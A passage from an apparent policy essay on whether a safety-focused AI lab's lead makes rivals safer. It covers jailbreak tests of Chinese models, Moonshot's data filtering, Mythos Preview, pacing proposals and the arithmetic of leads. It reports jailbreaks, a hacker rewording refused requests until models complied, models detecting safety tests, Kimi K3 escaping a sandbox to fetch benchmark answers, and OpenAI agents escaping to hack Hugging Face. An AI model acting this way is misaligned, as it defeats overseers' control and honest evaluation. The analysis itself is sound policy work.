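However, it no longer describes the best Chinese models. In July 2026 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 clearly malicious requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The tests may not be directly comparable, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

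The third figure seems to contradict this. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications, and that it refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test on it. GLM-5.2's results probably differ because the testers framed their requests differently. CAISI's malicious requests stated a harmful purpose. When CAISI set its ten exploit-building tasks without one, GLM-5.2 complied with all of them, just as it did for SaferAI. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai has evidently trained the model to recognise bad intentions when users declare them, but attackers have little reason to do so.

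GLM-5.3 did not clearly improve on this. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, and other attacks might have worked better on Claude. Still, Z.ai seems to have copied the delay from more cautious labs without getting much protection from it.

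Written safety commitments have often gone unfulfilled too. Singer (2025), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, described a surprising consensus on such commitments among leading American and Chinese developers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of them in December 2024. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from a later round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance among other signatories was patchy too. One of the original Chinese signatories in Seoul, Z.ai (then known as Zhipu), had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Next Web reports that it published none for GLM-5.2, which came out 16 months after that deadline.

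Shanghai AI Lab is the main exception. It worked with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI to publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with results from its own tests. The lab has state backing and doesn't depend on selling a model, so this is better evidence that safety methods can spread between countries than that competition makes them spread.

### Why Moonshot removed cyberattack data

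Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that a cheap follower can become more careful. Before training the model, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from both the text and the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81%, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

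The cut was modest, removing about a sixth of the new model's improvement over its predecessor, K3. Constantin reports that K3 had scored 33.3%, so the uncut version gained about 57 points and the released one about 48. Customers would notice little loss, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the measure frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that outsiders couldn't check the figures before the weights came out.

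Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a limit that rises as other labs' models improve. It reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which the uncut Kimi would have beaten but the released Kimi did not. If DeepSeek publishes a stronger model, Moonshot could release a stronger one too without breaking its commitment. A leading closed lab that advances the frontier would also loosen Moonshot's limit, if Moonshot counts closed models as part of the frontier.

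Regulation explains at most part of the decision. China proposed export controls on AI-driven malware technology about a week before the launch, and the proposal was still a draft open for public comment. Moonshot must have prepared its training data before the proposal, although it could have known that rules were coming.

Pressure on Moonshot's reputation had been building for longer. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and the British and American institutes tested K3's hacking skills before its weights were public. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot therefore has good reason to show foreign governments and customers that it can be trusted, whatever Anthropic does.

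The leaders' example may still have contributed. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot couldn't restrict access as Anthropic had, because it was going to publish the weights. The closer precedent is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 after filtering out some training data on chemical and biological weapons. Gpt-oss was much less capable than OpenAI's best model at the time. A lab that wants to teach open-weight developers how to be careful may do more by releasing an open model with such precautions than by having the strongest closed model.

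This is a single case with no inside account, but the best reading of the evidence is that Moonshot responded to scrutiny with a measure that cost it little. Scrutiny might prompt other followers to do the same, but it is less likely to make them adopt safeguards that reduce their sales.

### Which top?

Amodei's evidence for the race to the top is mainly that recruits told rival companies why they had chosen Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "a cool dynamic" but doubts how much the recruits' reasons reveal. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they praise the practice it is known for, and rivals overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. The exaggeration may even help in the short run, but it gives a company that responds to it more reason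 to advertise the practice than to make it effective.

His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it can also lead the race to the top on safety practices. Rivals feel pressure to join both races. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, its strategy speeds up AI progress in exchange for safety practices that won't be good enough when it matters. He adds that Amodei admits a lab can race to the top from second or joint first place, so Anthropic doesn't need to lead on capabilities.

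How much Mowshowitz's complaint matters depends on the danger in question. He grants that, in practice, safeguards deal with most of the problems with today's systems. Better refusals and screening are useful now even if they would fail against a superintelligence. His complaint is stronger for the most capable future systems, because nobody has shown that any lab's practices would control them, and the published frameworks have gaps and offer little reassurance.

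The scaling policies support his point about second place. But a lab can't demonstrate restraint with a capability it doesn't have, so no lab a year behind could have set the example Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview and gave defenders early access. Whether that example was worth the acceleration depends on who followed it. Z.ai waited two weeks, and Moonshot gave up a sixth of an improvement.

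### Which laws reach a cheap follower

Anthropic's example has led its nearest rivals to at least publish safety policies. Only law can push developers to adopt safety practices if they don't recruit from the same people or worry about their reputation abroad, and existing laws are poorly suited to such developers.

SB 53's framework requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, Z.ai would pass $500 million in 2028. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both compute thresholds.

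Cheaper training makes this problem worse. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A model with the same dangerous capability would then fall below California's limit without being any safer. Distillation makes training even cheaper for followers. A law based on what a model can do would avoid this, but somebody would have to test the model. The White House has a voluntary programme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't cover open ones yet.

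Chinese law influences Chinese developers most directly. The Future of Life Institute found that binding rules on labelling content and reporting incidents gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline than Western ones on some measures. But Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Developers show some sign of responding to their government's priorities. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, though the training text alone could account for part of that. The draft export controls would turn the government's attention to hacking. If they treat publishing a model's weights as an export, they could do more to restrain open releases than anything Anthropic has published.

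### Whether one unguarded follower undoes the benefit

Someone who wants to misuse AI can pick the most capable model that will help. If cᵢ is how good model i is at some harmful task, the ability within the attacker's reach is

available ability = max cᵢ, over the models without effective safeguards

Determined attackers can use the most capable poorly guarded model, however well the others are guarded. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% at building exploits and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If GLM-5.2 had been the best unguarded model, Anthropic's restrictions would have limited attackers to a model that scored 21% instead of one that scored 57%. That large benefit lasted until GLM-5.3 came out. The leaders' safeguards therefore deny determined attackers only the capabilities that poorly guarded followers haven't reached.

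Safeguards still help against less determined people. A model with trillions of parameters needs expensive hardware, so most people use one through a service, which can screen requests and close accounts. Good safeguards in popular products also stop misuse by people who wouldn't look for another model. Defenders also gain something from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's runaway agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

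Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it, follows a different arithmetic. Each developer adds its own risk. If developer i has a chance pᵢ of a disaster and the chances are independent, the total is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 34%. If three of them adopt a practice that cuts their risk to 2% each and the fourth does nothing, the total falls to 15%, compared with 8% if all four adopt it. In this example, most of the benefit remains even though one follower is careless. The leaders also reach each dangerous level of capability first, so their care matters earlier. Once the follower reaches that level, its carelessness matters just as much, unless the leaders have used the interval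 to build defences.

Leading labs have less to pass on about preventing loss of control. A Concordia AI report from May 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which suggests that it has problems of this kind. Anthropic's models have them too. In an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on recognising when it was being tested, the highest of any model. A model that can recognise tests may behave well only because it has noticed one. Clement Neo, whose company ran the evaluation, says the difference is that labs like Anthropic have invested heavily in research on the problem, while Chinese labs have concentrated on capability. That research could eventually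 help everyone, including followers that never adopt a safety policy, but for now Anthropic can share its findings about the problem more easily than a solution.

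## What a safety-focused lab can do with a lead of a few months

A lab that reaches a dangerous capability first can use its lead in two ways. It can hold the model back while it helps other people prepare for when anyone can have the capability, or it can slow its own work to make its models safer. People call both "buying time", but they depend on different leads. Preparation can continue until somebody offers the capability without effective safeguards, so a careful rival catching up does little harm. A lab that slows down, however, can lose its place to any rival that keeps going. In 2026 Anthropic had four or five months to help others prepare for its best hacking model, but its lead over OpenAI and Google was only weeks, and at times it had none.

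### Preparing others: Mythos Preview

The preparation window is the time between a dangerous capability appearing in a guarded model and becoming available without safeguards. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls a similar idea the adaptation buffer. A new capability is so expensive at first that only a few companies have it, and then it gets cheap and spreads. Toner argues that governments should use the buffer to prepare society, because permanently stopping the spread would take very intrusive controls. On this view, even a temporary lead is worth having if somebody uses the time to prepare.

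Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of what a safety-focused lab can do with a lead of a few months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the model had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news, on 7 April 2026, prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic shared the model with more than 50 organisations through Project Glasswing instead of selling it, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

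In April, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. At the 2025 rate, those fixes would have taken until late 2027.

Firefox is an easy case, though, because it has a capable security team and updates itself on most users' computers. A hospital scanner may run for years on software nobody updates. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone still using the old one. So the number of bugs fixed is only a rough guide to how many attacks Glasswing will prevent.

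The window lasted about four and a half months from the announcement, because GLM-5.3, a similar model with weak safeguards, was out by 21 August. Organisations outside Glasswing had less time than the partners. Many got their first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, in June, and its safeguards limit its use for security work.

Anthropic's share of the credit for this window is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. That is a reason to want some American lab to lead, and OpenAI was close behind with GPT-5.5, released the same month. Anthropic's distinct contribution was to give defenders the stronger model first, whereas anyone could use GPT-5.5. But the window also started to close because of Anthropic, since it showed every rival that such a model was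 possible.

### Was the debate about Mythos moot?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the security site Lawfare in June, Uren (2026) argued that restricting such models was already pointless. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not very skilled and often gave the models only vague instructions. He told them he had permission for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got the model to comply by rewording the request.

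Uren thinks an open model running on the man's own computer could now do the same job. He writes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to worry less about guardrails and export bans, and to secure their systems for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

He is right about ordinary hacking, but the debate about Mythos was about building exploits, a rarer skill in which June's open models were still far behind. The restriction kept a model with that skill from attackers until GLM-5.3 arrived. Not everyone has such a model on their desk yet, either. If models that run on a consumer graphics card stay about a year behind the frontier, that will happen around April 2027.

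Uren's advice would also be easier to follow under the policy he rejects. He wants organisations to tighten their security, and they can do more of that if attackers have to wait. He concludes from the story of the hacker that a model can't distinguish a criminal from a professional tester by reading their requests. If so, that supports Glasswing, because a lab has good reason to choose its customers before it gives them the model.

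### Biology takes longer

Once software defenders understand a flaw, they can often write a repair in days and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Defences against disease take much longer. The first covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and most of the world waited longer. A vaccine also has to match a particular germ, so nobody can make one now against a weapon that somebody might design next year. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and systems that detect outbreaks early work against many germs, but they require equipment in a great many places, which takes years to set up.

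A lab probably has no more time to prepare in biology than in computing. Anthropic first used its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution and without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Most estimates put open models less than ten months behind the frontier, so some had probably reached Opus 4's general level by spring 2026. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

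The danger may arrive more slowly than the advice, because an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. Some defences are also quick. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and a government could require them all to do so. Four months might be enough to persuade a government to start on the slower defences, but not nearly enough to finish them.

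### The proposals to slow down

A lab can help others prepare without slowing its own research. Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice, and labs have mostly offered to do it together. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause, but only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Scientific American quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who did not think the call was genuine and believed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

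The idea became much more popular after 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Within days, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours.

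Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They may all be safer if everyone slows down, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing, so each carries on. Even the signatories did not necessarily want AI to advance more slowly than it does now. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Dean Ball, who wrote that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

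In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

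He proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. This was the only step Anthropic could take alone. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify the results.

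The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to control the pace of frontier development and limit how quickly developers can use AI to improve AI. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

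The wait is meant to interrupt a loop in which each model speeds up the work on the next. Researchers would keep using the previous model, so research would continue at roughly its old speed. They would also have time to look for problems in the new model before using it to help build its successor.

A law like this would need a way to check when the wait began. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and perhaps later 90, but could keep training the model during the wait. If the law also stopped training, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate, ready to be used as soon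 as the wait ended.

### Is Anthropic slowing down?

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the wait on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. It calls this an experiment. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

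Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, as a reader pointed out in the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

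Anthropic has, awkwardly, been speeding up. METR, the non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and analysed about eleven weeks of internal data. AI companies give METR access to their models but don't pay it for such work. Anthropic had invited METR in, which most companies have not done.

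Six weeks make little difference to a lab moving at double speed. If the lab made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

METR's data end in late October, so they can't show whether the measures Anthropic announced in November will work. They do cover the weeks after Amodei's September essay, when Anthropic evidently did not slow down much.

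### How much delay the waits would cause

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) did a simpler calculation, assuming that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that nobody could stop and that no progress would happen during the waiting periods.

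| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | 2 weeks until AI research is automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait for six models | 84 days until AI that nobody can stop | Häggström |
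| 60-day wait for every model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every model | 2 months until AI research is automated, 3.5 to 5 months until nearly all white-collar work is | Lifland |

If a lab waits 60 days before using each new model, superintelligence arrives only about 120 days later, however many models the lab trains on the way. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can meanwhile use the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The six-week delay has an even smaller effect because the rest of the lab's research continues, although Lifland thinks the estimate of that effect is a little low.

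Lifland's figures for the waits are medians of very wide distributions, and Gould and Bostock's agreement with him is not independent evidence, because they relied on the same model. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for these waits to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that outcome, whatever others do.

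### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Whether Anthropic could afford a longer delay depends on its lead and on what its followers do in the meantime. Let L be the lead in months and D the delay, meaning how much later the leader reaches its next level of capability. Followers who learn from the leader's models may slow down too, so let c be the share of the delay that passes on to them. Then

remaining lead = L − D(1 − c)

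With a lead of four months and a delay of three, the leader keeps one month if the followers are unaffected (c = 0) and 2.5 months if half of the delay passes on to them (c = 0.5). If the leader repeats the delay n times and does nothing to rebuild its lead in between, the remaining lead is L − nD(1 − c):

| Three-month delays | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
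| One | 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Two | −2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Three | −5 | −0.5 | 2.2 |

A negative number means that the follower is ahead. These values are an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody has measured c.

The lead runs out when the total delay reaches L / (1 − c). For a four-month lead, that is four months at c = 0, eight at c = 0.5 and 20 at c = 0.8. To delay for a year, the leader would need c to be at least two-thirds, and for two years, at least five-sixths.

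The value of c also differs between rivals. It may be substantial for Chinese developers that distil American models, but it is close to zero for OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and delayed by three months alone, it would end up two months behind. An agreement or a law that made all three slow down equally would raise c to 1 among them, and none would lose its place. That is the main reason to prefer Amodei's legislation to a delay by Anthropic alone.

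Treating c as constant probably understates how much of the lead the first delay uses up. A developer four months behind still has better models to learn from when the leader stops, so it may hardly slow down until it has nearly caught up.

A leader can regain some of the lost time. If, as assumed earlier, its compute grows 5-fold a year and a follower's grows 3-fold, the lead grows by a little under two months a year. The leader would then need about ten months to recover the month and a half it loses from one delay at c = 0.5.

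D is also easy to get wrong. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's next level of capability arrived six weeks late, it would lose about a third of a four-month lead at c = 0. If Lifland is right that the delay to capabilities is only a few days, Anthropic would lose almost none of its lead but would also hardly slow the race. The six weeks may still be useful, because engineers who need that long to secure a model's weights need it however fast the rest of the lab is moving.

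### How much safety a lead can buy

Early in 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%. He thought it would be perhaps 20% in a scenario he considered optimistic for Anthropic, where the company had a three-month lead. He thought a lead of two or three years would make the risk substantially lower if Anthropic used it well for safety, but he did not expect Anthropic to get one.

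The 40% and 20% figures are one person's judgements, and the difference between them reflects both the three-month lead and the assumption that Anthropic is the company in front. Greenblatt's reasoning is more useful than his numbers. He doubts that current methods would control AI far more capable than people, and he thinks automated research could produce such AI quickly, so safety methods would have to improve radically within the same few months. He adds that progress might be so fast by then that using only a fifth or a tenth of the compute would not gain much time.

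He also points out that security at AI companies is so weak that the most capable attackers could steal a lab's models. A theft would reduce L to zero at once, whatever c is. This is a good reason to spend the first weeks of any delay on security, as Anthropic says it is doing.

Lifland wants much more time than Amodei does. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is, but a lab with a four-month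 lead can't secure as much time as either of them wants on its own.

*America First*, an essay written shortly after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, argues that the United States might be able to slow AI progress everywhere without a treaty. If Chinese labs make progress largely by learning from public American models, they will slow down when those models improve more slowly. American labs could keep their lead by continuing to improve their private models. *America First* presents this as speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models. That measurement would be a good guide to c.

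Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The claim that it could slow down alone is stronger, because it holds only if c stays high for as long as the slowdown lasts. If American labs stopped completely, a Chinese follower would overtake them in seven months to a year, on the rough estimates already given. A partial slowdown could last longer. The United States might therefore get the first of Amodei's extra years without China's agreement, but only if all the leading American labs slowed down together.

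## What a safety-focused lab could do other than lead

A lead of a few months is too short to finish the slower defences, and a lead of a few weeks over OpenAI and Google is too short for a lab to slow down alone. Leading may still be the best plan if the alternatives are worse. A safety-focused lab could choose to stay a few months behind, or stop training frontier models and work on safety from outside. It could also keep leading while trying to hold back the developers behind it, or accept that capabilities will spread and help society cope with them. These plans overlap, and Anthropic already campaigns for limits on Chinese developers and helps defenders through Project Glasswing. Only the first two plans would require a lab to give up its place at the front.

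### Staying a few months behind

A safety-focused lab could train large models and study them, but release nothing more capable than what other labs already sell. Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought the company had promised roughly this. Most safety research doesn't need the newest model, so the lab could learn most of what it wants without showing rivals what is possible next or giving distillers a better model to copy.

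Cheap AI makes the research easier. Suppose, as before, that frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency improves 10-fold. A lab content to be t years behind then needs only this fraction of the compute that the leader is using now:

1 / (5 × 10)ᵗ

That is 27% for a lab four months behind and 14% for one six months behind. Experiments and salaries would still be expensive, but the lab could avoid much of that cost too by starting from the open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would then know little about how the model came to behave as it does.

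But the same cheap models would make it hard for the lab to make money. The best open model is about three months behind on Raschka's index, so a lab that stayed six months behind would be selling a model worse than one anyone can download. It might keep an edge on unusual work, where open models trail by more than they do on general indexes. On Vercel's gateway, a token from an open model costs about a tenth as much as one from a closed model. If Anthropic had charged a tenth of its prices in the third quarter, the same usage would have brought in $1.7 billion instead of $17 billion. Its costs would also have been lower, but its actual computing bill was $9.9 billion.

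A developer with other income can afford to be behind, as Amazon can with Ergo. Anthropic has no other business to support it and must pay for enormous computing commitments. The plan suits a new lab, or a research group inside a large company, much better than it suits Anthropic.

A safety-focused lab that stayed behind the frontier might lose less influence than income, since Anthropic set an example on scaling policies while its models were behind OpenAI's. But such a lab would not have had Mythos Preview to give to defenders.

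The main objection is that one lab's restraint would hardly slow the field. If Anthropic had held back Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the public frontier on Epoch AI's index would have advanced at most two weeks later, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. So short a delay would not justify a lab giving up most of its income.

Holding back looks more worthwhile when it is limited to a single dangerous skill. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, so holding back there could have mattered more. A lab can also be behind in hacking while competing in everything else. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, with little loss in the model's other skills, although Moonshot's limit rises whenever another developer goes further.

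### Working outside the frontier labs

An organisation that trains no frontier models can test other labs' models, do safety research on open-weight models or work on policy. It has no sales to protect, so it can publish bad news about any lab, and it doesn't add to the competition to build frontier models. Evaluation is also cheap by industry standards. A full run of a long agent test with GPT-6 Astra costs $30,581, so $10 million would pay for more than 300 runs.

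Outsiders have changed what labs do, as METR did when it advised Anthropic on the first scaling policy. Sometimes a public complaint is enough. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed the policy.

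Outsiders can also prompt governments to act. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times published a report about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the scandal that followed. Eighteen days after the report, the Commerce Department issued a new rule on chip exports. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the report.

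Some people think most safety work belongs outside the labs. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, compares AI with aviation, where airlines employ their own safety staff rather than leaving safety to Boeing. American regulators have likewise told banks since 2011 to manage the risks of the financial models they use, even those built by others. The aviation comparison works well for ordinary failures, such as an AI agent with access to files it doesn't need. It is less helpful for a model that escapes during its developer's testing, because no customer has it yet.

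The essay concedes that some research depends on being close to a lab. Mechanistic interpretability depends on this less now that outside researchers can download open-weight models, but they still can't download models that labs keep private.

Outsiders are getting more access to such models. When Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators at Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but didn't make the same promise. California also passed two laws that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

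Still, outsiders mostly see what a lab lets them see. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only because Anthropic had invited it in. If everyone who cared about safety left the frontier labs, evaluators would have to ask for access from companies less interested in granting it. This is the best objection to leaving, but it applies much more to a whole company than to one person, because Anthropic can still give METR access after a researcher moves from one to the other.

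Leaving publicly can also draw attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The resignation went viral, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown soon afterwards. The timing doesn't show that the resignation prompted the call, since Amodei also had the attack on Hugging Face to consider.

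### Leading while slowing the followers

The third plan is to lengthen leads, given that they are short. Amodei set out Anthropic's version in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

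He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about that, since the most dangerous model might be one that China's army kept secret. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. A ban wouldn't help much there either, because it would restrict law-abiding American companies, which are unlikely to be the ones carrying out attacks.

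Amodei asked for three other things instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling.
- **Action against distillation.** It should deter industrial-scale operations, which let Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- **Mandatory testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

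The case for this plan is that it could turn a lead of a few months into one worth having. By the earlier rough estimate, strict chip controls and an end to distillation could extend the lead to about a year. Testing could stop a follower from cutting short the time to prepare by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, though it wouldn't lengthen the lead.

None of this would give Anthropic more lead time over OpenAI or Google. The measures are also in tension with each other. Amodei admits that testing has to be global to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. He may be right, but he would be asking for that cooperation while trying to deny China chips. The Chinese government has already denounced the American curbs as a threat to global supply chains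 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How much of this is law

In the United States, the three measures had got this far by early December 2026:

| Measure | Adopted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Licences for some exports to China; a tighter interim rule in November | Three bills due to join the yearly defence bill |
| Action against distillation | A federal advisory to developers | A bill to deter "model theft"; a bill for federal guidance |
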